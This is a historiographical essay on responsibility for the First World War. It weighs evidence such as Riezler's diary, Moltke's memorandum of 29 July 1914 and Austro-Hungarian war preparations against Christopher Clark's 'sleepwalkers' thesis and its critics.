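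Austria-Hungary did not hurry, and Germany went on supporting it. Mombauer reports that Münkler concedes Berlin made errors but mainly blames Russia. He writes that without Russia's mobilisation and declaration of war, only a third Balkan war would have broken out. In fact, Germany declared war on Russia. His argument also depends on German leaders having had good reason to expect Russia to let Serbia fall, but Grey had told them the opposite. On 4 December 1912 he warned their ambassador that Russia could not accept another humiliation like the one over Bosnia in 1909 and would take up arms for Serbia.

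### Riezler's diary

Bethmann Hollweg's papers have not survived, so historians rely on Kurt Riezler, his secretary and adviser, who kept a diary, to learn what he thought in July 1914. Afflerbach's *Ein Fukuyama seiner Zeit?* (2008) introduces a new printing of the diary and describes the long quarrel over it.

On 7 July, the day after the chancellor had confirmed the blank cheque, he gave Riezler a picture of Germany's military and diplomatic position that Riezler found shattering. Riezler wrote that he had not thought things so bad, because people outside the trade never saw the secret reports. Others have found two different explanations of German policy in his writings:

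- Andreas Hillgruber pointed in 1966 to a book that Riezler had published before the war. Riezler argued there that the Great Powers would no longer fight one another, because such a war would destroy them all, and that a skilful government could win limited gains by bluffing. Hillgruber suggested that German policy in July was a bluff of this kind, a calculated risk that failed.
- Karl Dietrich Erdmann, who edited the diary in 1972, emphasised the chancellor's fatalism. Bethmann Hollweg had said as early as 1911 that the people needed a war.

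Afflerbach thinks both explanations are right and complement each other. He is most struck by Riezler's silence. Riezler had argued in print that a great war had become an anachronism, but he did not argue back when his gloomy chief, Bethmann Hollweg, came to him. The historian Fritz Stern wrote in 1967 that the most damaging thing about Riezler's diary was its lack of passages showing Bethmann Hollweg working for peace.

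Historians have questioned whether Riezler wrote the July entries in July 1914. Erdmann was a declared opponent of Fischer, and the family kept the manuscript closed to other scholars, so Fischer's supporters suspected Erdmann of distorting the text. When Bernd Sösemann finally got permission to compare the edition with the original, he found extensive deletions that Erdmann had not mentioned. He mainly accused Erdmann of making an untidy mass of notebooks and loose sheets look neater than it was. Erdmann later gave a plausible explanation of the deletions, and in 1997 Volker Ullrich, a historian of imperial Germany who is critical of apologists, judged that most of the doubts about the July notes had not held up.

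Röhl rejects the July text. He says that somebody destroyed Riezler's first thirty volumes, which covered 1911 to 1914, probably as late as the 1950s or early 1960s, and that Riezler wrote the printed July entries after Germany's defeat to excuse his chief. He also cites a critical re-edition of the July text that *Historische Zeitschrift* published in 2014, too late for Ullrich or Afflerbach to take into account. The blog post *The Great War Revisted or the Last Gasp of the 'Old Hats'?* calls Röhl's claim absurd and notes that Mombauer, whom it describes as Röhl's protégée, makes heavy use of the diary in her collection of documents. Her use of the diary is a point against Röhl, though it doesn't settle when Riezler wrote the entries.

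If Röhl is right, the diary loses much of its value as a defence of Bethmann Hollweg but less of its value as evidence against him, because someone trying to improve his chief's reputation would be unlikely to invent damaging passages. The gloom of 7 July is the hardest part to judge, since it may be an honest report or a later attempt to present a chancellor with no way out. Riezler's book on bluffing avoids this problem because it came out before the war, but it proves only that the chancellor's adviser held the theory.

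### Gunboats on the Danube

The evidence from Vienna is simpler. On 7 July Baron Giesl, the Austro-Hungarian envoy in Belgrade, was ordered to break off relations whatever Serbia's answer to the ultimatum. Mombauer cites the Austrian historian Manfried Rauchensteiner, who found that as early as 21 July the Austro-Hungarian command ordered its river monitors, small armoured warships on the Danube, to make ready. The order was to take effect on 23 July, the day the ultimatum reached Belgrade, and the whole Danube fleet was to mobilise by then.

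Mombauer concludes that Vienna expected a refusal and had written its note to get one. No Serbian answer could have satisfied Giesl's instructions, so the order to the monitors cannot be excused on the grounds that armed forces always prepare for the worst. Without those instructions, that defence might work. Krumeich makes much the same one for Russia, whose decision of 24 and 25 July to prepare a partial mobilisation he regards as "armed diplomacy", a threat that left room for talks. Giesl's instructions also make it matter much less whether Serbia's reply was, as Clark argues, more evasive than historians usually say.

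The gunboats are evidence of a decision to fight Serbia, which is consistent with all three accounts of German policy. Mulligan finds the Austro-Hungarian ministers oddly incurious about Russia. In their July discussions they concentrated on the Balkans and gave little attention to what the rest of Europe might do. Yet they had sent Count Hoyos to Berlin largely because they feared Russia, so they were aware of the danger of a wider war but largely left Germany to deal with it.

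### A diary entry and a letter from the first days of August

On 1 August Admiral Müller noted with satisfaction in his diary that Germany looked like the attacked party, and Mombauer takes the entry as evidence that Berlin had waited for Russia on purpose. The generals had pleaded to begin preparations, but the civilian leaders held them back until 31 July, when they had confirmation of Russia's general mobilisation.

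This restraint could also mean that Bethmann Hollweg was leaving time for peace, and the French government took similar care over appearances. Müller's private satisfaction makes the innocent explanation harder to accept. He wrote that Germany had been made to *appear* attacked, and in 1912 he had wanted a war that began this way, with the other side in the wrong. But he was a court admiral and did not make the chancellor's policy. And by 1 August he was describing how a war had begun, which is weak evidence that anyone had arranged it in June.

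Röhl adds that in the same days an observer saw "beaming faces everywhere" in the Prussian war ministry at the news of Russia's mobilisation, and that the Kaiser called for champagne when it briefly seemed that Britain would stay neutral. The champagne is more interesting, because Wilhelm was toasting the prospect of a war against only France and Russia, which he was evidently prepared to fight.

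On 3 August Count Hugo von Lerchenfeld, who represented Bavaria in Berlin, wrote to his superior in Munich that everyone would apparently be against Germany, but that he shared the military's confidence in success. Mombauer quotes him against the American historian Sean McMeekin, who maintains that the Germans went to war expecting to lose. The letter is good evidence against McMeekin, and the memoirs of Wilhelm Groener, a senior general staff officer, also contradict him. The letter is less useful for explaining the blank cheque, because Lerchenfeld wrote it four weeks later, after Germany had declared war on Russia, when people around him had every reason to sound confident. Mombauer thinks Germany's leaders may have felt both superior for the moment and afraid of the future, and acted on both feelings.

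### Which reading fits best?

Bethmann Hollweg's behaviour in the last days of July is better evidence for choosing between the three accounts than any of the diaries. Levy thinks the chancellor most wanted a local war, could tolerate a continental war against Russia and France, and dreaded a world war that included Britain. By late July, on this reading, he preferred even the continental war to a peace that favoured Austria-Hungary. On the evening of 29 July, he learned from his ambassador in London that Britain would fight if Germany attacked France. He then sent Vienna several telegrams urging it to stop at Belgrade, and in one of them threatened to abandon his ally. Meanwhile, Moltke was urging the Austrians on.

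Bethmann Hollweg would have had little reason to try to stop a European war just as it was arriving if he had planned one, and Otte takes his reversal as proof that he had not. The reversal is nearly as hard to reconcile with Münkler's view that he wanted only a local war, because he should then have pulled back on 26 July, when Russia began to prepare, instead of waiting for the threat from Britain. His conduct also followed the pattern of December 1912, when the same government was ready to fight Russia and France over Serbia but retreated after hearing from London. In 1914 the warning came after Austria-Hungary had declared war, and the retreat failed.

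Krumeich best explains German and Austrian risk-taking. He calls it a *va banque* game, a bet of everything on one card, meant to free Austria-Hungary from Serbian pressure and to discover how far Russia was ready for war. If Russia gave way, the Central Powers would win a great diplomatic victory. If it fought, Germany would have a war that many of its leaders thought they would lose if it came after 1917. Krumeich is not a follower of Fischer. Die Zeit's *Zündschnur und Pulverfass* (2013) recalls that he had welcomed the chance to abandon the belief that German ambitions for world power were the main cause of the war. He thinks the motive was fear of the future, but he still gives Germany the greatest responsibility for the way the war began, because it turned a Balkan quarrel into a test of Russia.

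A weak point in his reading is that a test needs someone to run it, and Otte doubts that anyone in Berlin was coordinating policy. Moltke, the Kaiser and the chancellor wanted different things. Moltke wanted the war that Fischer describes. On the afternoon of 5 July, the Kaiser seems to have expected something close to Münkler's limited strike. Krumeich's gamble best fits the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, whose papers are missing.

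## Were the leaders of 1914 blind, negligent or reckless?

Krumeich calls German policy in July 1914 a gamble, which implies that German leaders knew it could fail. Clark says that the leaders were blind to how horrible the war would be. Both can be right, because leaders can see that war is possible and have little idea what it would be like. We can distinguish four states of mind that someone can have towards a bad outcome, much as criminal lawyers do.

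| State of mind | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | He does not know of the risk and could not reasonably have known. | Nobody in his position had the information, and well-informed people were as surprised as he was. |
| Negligence | He fails to notice a risk that he should have noticed. | Warnings were within his reach, it was his job to weigh them, and his papers and preparations ignore them. |
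| Recklessness | He notices the risk and goes ahead. | He named the danger, or took precautions against it, before he acted. |
| Intent | He wants the outcome. | He works to bring it about, turns down easy ways of avoiding it, and is disappointed when it recedes. |

Letters from July 1914 are better evidence of what the leaders foresaw than later memoirs, because after 1918 almost everyone had a motive for claiming either that he had foreseen the disaster or that nobody could have.

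The same man can also intend one outcome and be reckless about another. On 8 July a senior Austrian official wrote privately that Vienna and Berlin were in complete agreement, and that Serbia must be attacked "even at the risk of a world war". The British military historian Gary Sheffield quotes the letter as evidence against Germany in *Was Anyone Responsible for WW I*, a 2014 review of books on the subject. The letter shows intent towards a war with Serbia and recklessness towards a general one. It doesn't show what the official thought a world war would be like, which is what Clark's claim is about.

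### Did they expect a short war?

For a long time historians thought the leaders of 1914 had expected a short war. In 1958 the American historian Bernadotte Schmitt wrote that most people had thought the struggle would be brief. Lancelot Farrar's *The short-war illusion* (1972), an article on German strategy in the first months of the war, gave the idea its usual name. By the 1980s it was the consensus, together with the view that Europe's armies had an exaggerated faith in attack, a "cult of the offensive". If this is right, the leaders gambled because they imagined a campaign of a few months.

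In *Imagined War*, David Morgan-Owen (2025) reviews the later research and finds it hard to believe that leaders on any side agreed that the war would be short. Much of the older case that they did rested on war plans, above all the German plan to defeat France in about six weeks. But German planners wanted a quick victory because they feared a long war, in which the Entente's greater wealth and population would give it an advantage, so their plan is poor evidence that they expected a short one.

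French evidence points the same way. Ferdinand Foch, the French army's best-known advocate of attack, wrote before the war that modern wars would absorb all of a nation's resources. Joseph Joffre, who commanded the French army in 1914, meant his opening offensives to tie down German troops while Russia advanced in the east, and did not expect them to win the war. The British government began to raise a mass army that could not be ready until well into 1915, with remarkably little political argument. It made these decisions after declaring war, so they are weaker evidence of what ministers had expected in July. Morgan-Owen traces the famous phrase "over by Christmas" to the recruiting season of 1914, when people used it to reproach men who had not yet enlisted.

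The older view is partly right, though. Some French and Russian planners thought that British sea power would defeat Germany within four months. Oliver Stein's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, published by 1914-1918-Online, finds that German officers disagreed among themselves. Alfred von Schlieffen, who drew up the plan, was convinced that Germany could beat France within weeks, and many officers in the general staff and the Prussian war ministry believed that a war between armies of millions had to be short. Two leading military writers, Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume, expected a long one. So a senior officer in Berlin might well have believed in a short war, but he almost certainly knew that respected colleagues did not.

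According to Stein, they did agree that the next war would be terribly destructive. This matters more for Clark's claim than the war's expected length, because a six-week war can be horrible too.

Civilian ministers left less evidence of what they expected. Many despaired in the last days of peace, which Morgan-Owen takes as a sign that few counted on a swift victory. In January 1913 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, told Jules Cambon, the French ambassador in Berlin, that a European war would be a terrible misfortune for everybody except Japan and the United States, and that posterity would treat them all as fools if they failed to avoid it (quoted at the opening of a German book on the outbreak of the war, Militzke Verlag, 2010). A chancellor could be expected to deplore war to a French diplomat, but the detail about Japan and the United States suggests that he had thought about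 who would gain.

### A banker's forecast

The most thorough warning came from a civilian, the Warsaw banker Jan Bloch, who spent eight years on a six-volume study of future war, published in Russian in the late 1890s. In *Is War Now Impossible?*, the English abridgement of 1899, Bloch told the journalist W. T. Stead that war between the two great alliances had become impossible. He meant that nobody could win it, and that any attempt to fight it would "result in suicide" and destroy every existing political system.

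Bloch began with firepower. Ulrich Herrmann (2016) quotes some of his figures in *The Great War*, an article in memory of Bloch. In the Franco-German war of 1870 an artillery shell burst into 37 splinters, and by the 1890s the number was between 300 and 800. The armies of 1870 lost 9 per cent of their strength. Bloch reckoned that the new weapons were forty times as effective, which implied losses of 360 per cent. He knew that this was absurd, and took it to mean that each army could now destroy many times more men than its enemy could field.

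From this he concluded that attackers could not cross the ground in front of the defenders. After a first slaughter both sides would dig in, and the war would become "a kind of stalemate". A New Zealand newspaper reprinted that passage in November 1918 under the heading *A True Forecast*. Supplies would then decide the outcome. Food would run short at home, and exhausted peoples would overthrow the governments that could not make peace. The monarchies in Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary fell in 1917 and 1918.

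Officers knew of Bloch's book. Bloch said that the Tsar had the Russian war ministry examine it, and that its experts thought every staff officer should have a copy. Their only serious disagreement with him was over the bayonet, which he considered obsolete and General Dragomirov did not. Herrmann says that, on the whole, senior generals did not take Bloch seriously. Hans Delbrück, a military historian in Berlin, did take him seriously and granted that his picture of battle was realistic. Delbrück added that even Germany's generals admitted they had "no idea what a future battle will be like".

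This is close to a clear case of negligence, since the warning was in print in several languages and it was the generals' job to read such things. But they had some excuse. The Russo-Japanese War had seemed to show that attacking regardless of casualties worked. Bloch's economics were also partly misleading, because he thought a modern society could not sustain a great war. The Prussian war ministry also thought modern economies were fragile, and drew the comfortable conclusion that whoever lost the early battles would give up. In fact, the main belligerents kept fighting for years.

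Bloch also misjudged leaders. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Bloch, Jan Gotlib* (2014), he believed that they acted rationally, and so concluded that no one would start a war that endangered mankind.

### Moltke's memorandum of 29 July 1914

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, expected a ruinous war but did not back away from it. His uncle, the elder Moltke, had warned in 1890 that the next war might last seven years, or thirty. According to Stein, the nephew was also convinced that the war would be long, however the Schlieffen Plan turned out. He tried to build up stocks for it, but the war ministry stopped him. He also dropped the part of the plan that sent troops through the Netherlands, so that a blockaded Germany could keep importing through a neutral neighbour. This left the German advance a narrower corridor and forced him to plan a surprise attack on the Belgian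 fortress of Liège at the very start.

On 29 July, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia and the day before Russia ordered general mobilisation, Moltke sent Bethmann Hollweg an appraisal of the situation. The online collection German History in Documents and Images has it in English and German. Moltke (1914), in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, the English version, describes how a local war would spread:

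1. If Austria-Hungary marches into Serbia, it will face a superior Russian force as well as the Serbs, so it will have to mobilise the other half of its army.
2. Once it does so, a clash with Russia is inevitable, and Germany's alliance obliges it to mobilise too.
3. Russia then mobilises its remaining districts and declares that Germany is attacking it, which brings in France under its treaty with Russia.
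4. At that point "the mutual destruction of the civilized states of Europe can begin".

Only a miracle, he wrote, could still prevent a war that would destroy "almost all of European civilization" for decades to come.

The German is, if anything, harsher than the English translation. Where the translator writes "destruction", Moltke (1914), in *Intervention der Armee anlässlich der Julikrise*, uses *Zerfleischung*, which means tearing flesh to pieces. The translation says the war is "destined to" destroy civilisation, but the German uses a plain future tense and says the war will annihilate the culture of almost the whole of Europe. The translation also says Germany does not want "to be the cause" of the war, which sounds like worry about blame, while the original says Germany does not want to bring the war about.

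Moltke wanted to know as soon as possible whether Russia and France were willing to fight, because Germany's military position was getting worse by the day. Instead of recommending caution, he was urging the Austrians on, although by his own reasoning their full mobilisation would make a clash with Russia inevitable.

Moltke was plainly neither ignorant of the danger nor negligent about it, since he had noticed it and prepared for it. If he overlooked anything, it was his own part in the chain of events. His memorandum presents every step as something Russia forces on the others. It does not mention Belgium, Britain or his own decision in 1913 to cancel the plan for a main deployment in the east. After that decision, Germany could no longer fight Russia without attacking France first, so France's treaty obligations hardly mattered.

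Moltke had a defence against the obvious charge of recklessness, which was that he believed the war was coming anyway. If he was right, hurrying did not make war more likely and only improved Germany's chances of surviving it. Stein describes the same fatalism spreading through the general staff before 1914. The defence is a bad one, because the Great Powers had avoided a general war in 1912 and 1913, and on the evening of 29 July Bethmann Hollweg began trying to stop the Austrians at Belgrade. Moltke said it would take a miracle to prevent the war. Such a miracle would have had to look something like Bethmann Hollweg's effort, which Moltke was working against.

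Moltke wanted a war, as his calls for one since 1912 show, but nothing suggests that he wanted the ruin of Europe. He did write, however, that the war *would* destroy Europe's civilisation, not just that it might. Someone who is certain that an act will cause harm and does it anyway, without desiring the harm, falls somewhere between recklessness and intent. Moltke therefore intended the war and was at least reckless about the ruin.

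He may not have meant what he wrote. He blames Russia throughout the memorandum, and every government that week was collecting evidence that it had not wanted war. But a forecast of general ruin fit awkwardly with his argument for acting quickly, and his attempts to stockpile supplies show that he had expected a long war well before he needed an excuse.

A defender of Clark might answer that Moltke predicted the destruction of Europe without imagining it. He gives it half a sentence, and spends more of the paper on Austria-Hungary's patience and Serbia's crimes. Perhaps he did feel very little. But if predicting that war will annihilate European civilisation does not count as seeing its horror, it is hard to think of any document that could be evidence against Clark.

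Historians have tried to explain why the German General Staff was willing to fight despite such doubts. Stig Förster's *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914* (1995) calls the short-war illusion a myth in its subtitle. According to Morgan-Owen, Förster argued that German officers owed their high position in society to the promise that they could deliver victories, so they could not easily admit that victory was doubtful. Holger Herwig reached similar conclusions and saw in them a "much darker side" to Berlin's decision. Morgan-Owen adds that leaders in Vienna and St Petersburg also feared looking weak.

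### Would Verdun have stopped them?

In a passage that Mombauer quotes, Krumeich writes that in July the leaders were not yet thinking about the scale of the disaster they were risking. He has no doubt that they would have shown less excitement and irresponsibility if they had known that the war would lead to Verdun and the Somme, the great battles of 1916. In five months on the Somme alone, the British lost 420,000 men killed, wounded, missing or captured, the French 204,000 and the Germans 465,000. Krumeich has criticised Clark sharply, but both think that the leaders accepted the risk of a war much worse than the one they had in mind.

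We can't test whether the leaders of July 1914 would have chosen differently with better information, but some governments did choose war after others had shown what it was like. Morgan-Owen points to the Ottoman Empire, Italy, Bulgaria and Romania, whose leaders decided that need and opportunity outweighed the difficulties. Romania joined in August 1916, during the fighting at Verdun and on the Somme, so knowing about the slaughter was evidently not enough to keep a government out. The comparison is imperfect, because these countries could not have prevented the war by staying neutral, whereas a chancellor or foreign minister in July 1914 still could have prevented it. They also hoped to share in a victory for which others had done most of the fighting.

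Bethmann Hollweg's late reversal, after the warning from London, is better evidence for Krumeich's view. If the prospect of one more enemy could change his mind, a clear picture of the Somme might have changed it earlier. It would probably not have changed the mind of Moltke, who already expected something like it.

How bad a war would be also matters less to someone who doubts that it will happen. Afflerbach has called the war "a consequence of carelessness caused by overconfidence", which fits Clark's point that repeated crises had dulled the leaders' sense of danger. Such carelessness is negligence. Sheffield, summarising the American historian Geoffrey Wawro, gives a less innocent account of Vienna's leaders, who did not want a general war and knew very well that attacking Serbia might bring in Russia, but let wishful thinking prevail. On this account they were reckless, because they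 noticed the danger and then talked themselves into believing it was small.

### The historians who reject the word

The Canadian historian Gordon Martel writes that the men of July 1914 "did not walk in their sleep" and "knew what they were doing". He adds that they were neither stupid nor ignorant, and that they calculated their choices carefully. Jörn Leonhard, who wrote a large German history of the war, says Europe's leaders were "certainly no sleepwalkers in the sense of acting unconsciously". Michael Epkenhans wants historians to give up the term "war guilt". He also wants them to give up "sleepwalkers", because Bethmann Hollweg, Berchtold, Poincaré, Sazonov and Grey "knew exactly what they were doing or not doing". Sheffield agrees that the key players knew their paths "all too well".

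All four are right that the leaders were not sleepwalking in the everyday sense. The letter of 8 July is enough to show this for Vienna, as Moltke's memorandum is for the German general staff. But Clark never said that the leaders acted unconsciously. Leonhard's qualification, "in the sense of", leaves room for Clark's own meaning. Epkenhans writes about what the leaders were *doing*, but people can know exactly what they are doing and still misjudge the consequences. Martel goes furthest when he denies that they were ignorant. Yet he also says that their choices rested on assumptions, attitudes and experiences built up over the years, and that is where Clark would look for their blindness.

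Clark's sense of sleepwalking therefore holds up against these objections, though it excuses the leaders less than it seems to. They had plenty of information about modern war, so anyone who failed to see its horror was negligent about that, as well as reckless about the war itself. The stronger evidence against his sense comes from officers such as Moltke, who expected a long or terribly destructive war and planned for it anyway. The description on Clark's last page, "watchful but unseeing", may suit some of the ministers, who knew that war was a danger and seem to have thought little about the trenches, but it does not suit Moltke.

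## Does the metaphor spread the blame too evenly?

Clark's word may fit some of the ministers of 1914 and still mislead readers about blame, because people don't ordinarily blame a sleepwalker. *Der Spiegel* asked Clark whether he would have held his brother, who sleepwalked as a small boy, responsible if he had hurt someone. Clark said of course not, since a sleepwalker is not culpable. El Temps published the interview in Catalan as *La guerra que va capgirar el món* (2014).

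Critics of the title seldom spell out their objection step by step, but it runs roughly like this:

1. A sleepwalker does not choose what he does.
2. People who did not choose are not responsible for the result, so no sleepwalker is more responsible than another.
3. If the leaders in every capital were sleepwalkers, none of them was more responsible for the war than the rest.
4. But some of them chose to start the fighting while others were still proposing talks, and those who did so were more responsible.

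Anyone who accepts the last statement has to give up the idea that all the leaders were sleepwalkers in the everyday sense. Clark avoids the problem because he thinks his sleepwalkers made their decisions freely, as he told the journalists. He also doesn't need everyone to be sleepwalking at once. Kemp and Meduna (2014), in *Are We Sleepwalking Towards War?*, quote him as saying that in the Crimean crisis of that spring there was "only one sleepwalker", Vladimir Putin, which he evidently did not mean as an excuse.

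The way Clark tells the story may still spread the blame evenly. According to a 2014 post on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, his conclusion gives leaders in the five Great Powers and in Belgrade "somewhat equal responsibility". Krumeich and Röhl, according to the same post, fear that "relativizing" German responsibility will bring back a more assertive German nationalism. Their fear, even if justified, is not evidence about who was responsible in 1914. The better argument against equal blame is based on what each government did.

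### Who struck first

Mombauer gives great weight to Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on 28 July and the shelling of Belgrade that night. She calls them the first acts of war and thinks leaders in Vienna meant them to make a peaceful outcome unlikely, since mediation proposals were still under consideration. Sean McMeekin, who puts much of the blame on Russia, attaches little importance to the declaration. He thinks it only confirmed that Vienna wanted to fight Serbia and gave Russia a pretext for preparations already under way. Mombauer answers that wanting a war is different from declaring one, and that an attack on a country under Russia's protection gave Russia a reason to act, not just a pretext. She also quotes Manfried Rauchensteiner's judgement that from 28 July nobody who was halfway informed could doubt that Russia would intervene.

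An obvious reply to her case is that Russia had begun its preparations two days before the declaration. Whether Austria-Hungary or Russia went first therefore depends on whether preparations count. The historian Keith Neilson thought they did not: "To prepare to defend oneself is not the same as throwing the first punch."

Neilson's distinction is sound, but the Schlieffen Plan made it hard to apply in 1914. Krumeich points out that the plan's strict timetable left German politicians hardly any room to negotiate, so Germany's own planners had created much of the pressure on the country.

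The French and German plans for Belgium are better evidence of unequal responsibility than the order of events. Military planners in both countries thought that the way to a quick victory was through neutral Belgium. The French government ordered its generals to drop the idea for political and diplomatic reasons, but Germany's political leaders raised no objection, and Germany invaded. France had a selfish motive for its restraint, since it needed Britain's support, but Germany had just as strong a motive to keep Britain out of the war.

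Mombauer thinks nearly all the leaders believed by the end that they could act in only one way, and she quotes King George V asking the American ambassador, "what else could we do?" But she wants historians to explain why governments reacted to their predicaments so differently.

### How historians rank the powers

Hardly any historian now blames only one state, but many still hold some states or leaders more responsible than others. In the 1990s the leading German historians, including Hans-Ulrich Wehler, agreed on what Epkenhans calls the "special responsibility" of the German Reich. In July 2014 Winkler wrote that the most reliable authors still placed the main responsibility on Germany, or on Germany and Austria-Hungary. Mombauer reports the verdicts below, which come from books published around the centenary.

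| Historian | Who bears most responsibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volker Berghahn | The German and Austrian emperors and their advisers | Berlin and Vienna remain the best places to look for why war broke out. |
| Max Hastings | Germany | It could have restrained Austria-Hungary, and it accepted a general war because it believed it could win. |
| Gerd Krumeich | The Kaiser, Bethmann Hollweg and the military men around Moltke | They pursued a policy of threat, bluff and blackmail. |
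| Margaret MacMillan | Austria-Hungary, Germany and Russia | Austria-Hungary was determined to destroy Serbia, Germany backed it to the hilt, and Russia was impatient to mobilise. |
| Jörn Leonhard | Germany and Britain | Both could have calmed the crisis, but Germany issued the blank cheque and Britain left the others guessing. |
| Sean McMeekin | Princip and his fellow plotters, then Austria-Hungary | They acted, and the others reacted. |
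| Thomas Otte | Leaders in every capital except London | They were reckless, and statecraft failed almost everywhere. |

These historians disagree partly because they measure responsibility in different ways. McMeekin's stated rule is that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and that an action is worse than the reaction to it. Leonhard looks for the governments that could have stopped the crisis, which leads him to Britain's responsibility, though Britain would rank near the bottom under McMeekin's rule. McMeekin's ranking has also changed. In 2011, writing about Russia's ambitions to conquer Constantinople and the Straits, he called the war "Russia's war even more than it was Germany's".

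Germany ranks high on all of these measures. Its government issued the blank cheque before Russia had done anything, could have prevented the war by refusing it, and later declared war on Russia and invaded Belgium. Britain ranks high only if failing to prevent the war counts as much as starting it, and Serbia only if the murders count for more than the decisions that followed them. A judgement that holds on every measure is more reliable than one that depends on the choice of measure, so Germany's consistently high ranking is the best reason for thinking that the blame was unequal.

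The entries in the table do not all deserve the same trust. Hastings wrote to show that Britain had to fight, and German guilt supported his argument. Nobody can know that Vienna and Berlin were worse than the other capitals without looking at the others, though Berghahn says that scholars need not make a "roundtrip through the capitals of Europe" to find out whether other leaders were more responsible. Clark's account of the other capitals makes the comparison easier, even for those who reject his conclusions.

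In *The Causes of the First World War*, Mombauer (2024) asks why historians have argued about the war's causes "for so long and with such ferocity". According to Nofi, in *Book Review*, she finds that most scholars now agree that Germany was not solely responsible, but still disagree about how to divide the responsibility.

### Clark's replies

Clark doubts that historians need to "rank the states according to their respective share in responsibility". In *Der Griff nach der Weltmacht*, an interview for Die Zeit, Hofmann and Scholter (2013) pressed him on the *Panther*, the gunboat that Germany sent to Morocco in 1911. Clark agreed that sending it was a provocation, but said that French hawks had already decided to act as though Germany did not exist and that Spain had already sent troops. When everyone provokes everyone else, he said, it is no longer useful to ask whose provocation was worse,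 and historians should ask why the system worked so badly.

That is a good reason not to start a history with blame. It doesn't show that the provocations were equally bad, or that nobody can compare them once the history is written.

Clark refuses to rank the powers by blame, but he gave an opinion on the ranking when his El Temps interviewers asked why Germany was not the main culprit. He said that it had a share of the blame and nothing more. He also conceded that the war would surely not have happened if the Kaiser had refused to help Austria-Hungary, but argued that Great Powers do not behave like that, because they are great through ruthlessness and not through kindness. Yet he told Hofmann and Scholter that Germany had worked with Britain towards a settlement during the Balkan Wars, which outraged the Austrians and made them fear that their ally would desert them. So Germany had disappointed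 its ally not long before, and could have done so again.

Two other scholars seem to support Clark, though neither settles how to divide the responsibility. In 2014 the American historian Samuel Williamson titled a chapter on the July Crisis "The Erosion of the German Paradigm", and he was right that historians no longer explain the war mainly by decisions made in Berlin. But that change doesn't establish how much of the blame was Germany's. Epkenhans lists several historians, including Krumeich, Mombauer and himself, who still consider Germany's share the largest while accepting that others were also responsible.

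In his essay for New Left Review, Perry Anderson attributes the even-handedness he admires in Clark partly to Clark's distance from the war, in both geography and generation. Clark said something similar about his Australian background, adding that he wanted to get away from the odd habit of assuming that the British were always right. Distance helps a historian hold everyone to the same standard, but a historian who does so can still assign very different amounts of blame.

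Anderson suggests that Clark gave less space to the domestic politics of Germany, France, Britain and Russia partly because other historians had covered them. That is reasonable in a book for specialists, but most buyers of a bestseller have not read those historians and will not know what Clark left out.

### Serbia and the refusal to blame

Mombauer observes that Clark's critical view of Serbia "sits somewhat uneasily" with his wish to end the blame game. Clark's opening chapter describes the palace murders of 1903 in gory detail, calling them "an orgy of violence", and he writes that the crisis of 1914 began with "a squad of suicide bombers". He also says that since Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces massacred thousands of Bosnian Muslims in 1995, it has been harder to see Serbia as merely a victim of the Great Powers.

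The journalists in the El Temps interview asked Clark what 1995 had to do with 1914. He agreed that nobody should interpret Serbia's history through Srebrenica and denied any wish to speak ill of the Serbs, but said that without Balkan nationalism there would have been no world war in 1914. He may well be right, but he had conceded the same about the Kaiser's promise. Yet he devotes sixty pages to Serbian nationalism and treats the German promise as normal Great Power behaviour.

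Clark can fairly defend the space he gives to Serbia, because earlier historians had neglected it. Fischer's *Griff nach der Weltmacht* does not even mention Franz Ferdinand. But Clark could have filled this gap without calling the assassins suicide bombers. When he spoke of 1914 to Kemp and Meduna, he said the five major powers had been sleepwalking. Serbia was not one of them, so whatever excuse the word offers does not apply to it.

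### Did all the powers share one political culture?

Clark's claim that the crisis was "the fruit of a shared political culture" spreads the blame more evenly than the word "sleepwalkers" does. If paranoid and belligerent men were in charge everywhere, the war could have started almost anywhere. Winkler replies that every country had a war party but Germany's was much stronger than Britain's or France's, which he attributes to the German constitution. The chancellor answered to the Kaiser, not to parliament, and the Kaiser could give military orders without any minister's signature.

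Winkler adds evidence about the mood on the German right, which feared the rise of the Social Democrats. In August 1911 the conservative newspaper *Die Post* reported a strong conviction that war would clear up Germany's political situation. That November, the Social Democratic leader August Bebel quoted such articles in parliament to warn of a world war. According to the official record, this drew "great amusement" and shouts from the right that things were better after every war.

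Laughter in parliament is weak evidence about a decision made three years later. Bethmann Hollweg did not share the right's hopes and expected a world war to strengthen the Social Democrats and perhaps bring down the monarchy. Krumeich also thinks it impossible to prove that Bethmann Hollweg, the Tsar or Poincaré acted in July 1914 for domestic reasons. Winkler's constitutional argument is stronger, and the decisions about Belgium support it, because France's parliamentary government overruled its generals while Germany's imperial government did not try to. But Bethmann Hollweg held the generals back until 31 July, so Germany's civilians were not powerless.

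Bethmann Hollweg believed that responsibility was both shared and unequal. After he fell from office, he told a member of parliament that all nations were guilty and that Germany had "a great guilt among the many". He called the war a preventive war "in a certain sense" and blamed the generals for insisting that Germany could still fight without defeat then but not two years later. Winkler concludes that the chancellor behaved like a gambler making his last throw rather than a sleepwalker.

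Everyone who contributed to the tensions before the war may have underestimated its horrors, but some can still be more responsible for it than others. Krumeich writes that the Central Powers bear the main responsibility "because they lit the powder keg", though they were not solely to blame for how much fuel had piled up.

### Relief in Germany

When the German translation came out in September 2013, Hofmann and Scholter warned Clark in an interview that Germans would read it as playing down their responsibility, and would say again that everybody had somehow slithered into war. Clark called that phrase, which was Lloyd George's, nonsense and said that the Germans had not got into the war innocently. The Polish journalist Adam Krzemiński, who also took part, suggested that they had acted willingly and with open eyes, and Clark agreed, repeating the words.

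Many German readers took the book the way the interviewers had feared. It had sold 160,000 copies in Germany by January 2014 and 200,000 by April, compared with 50,000 for Münkler's history of the war. Florian Illies's cultural history of 1913 sold about 460,000, so Clark was not the only reason for the public interest. The journalist Cora Stephan wrote that Clark had buried the thesis of Germany's main responsibility "six-feet deep". Afflerbach wrote in an early review that the Germans were guilty of the war but no more so than others. According to the Irish Times article *Historians’ dispute in Germany over a bestseller*, Clark's thesis was that all of Europe's powers carried blame, and younger German historians applauded it.

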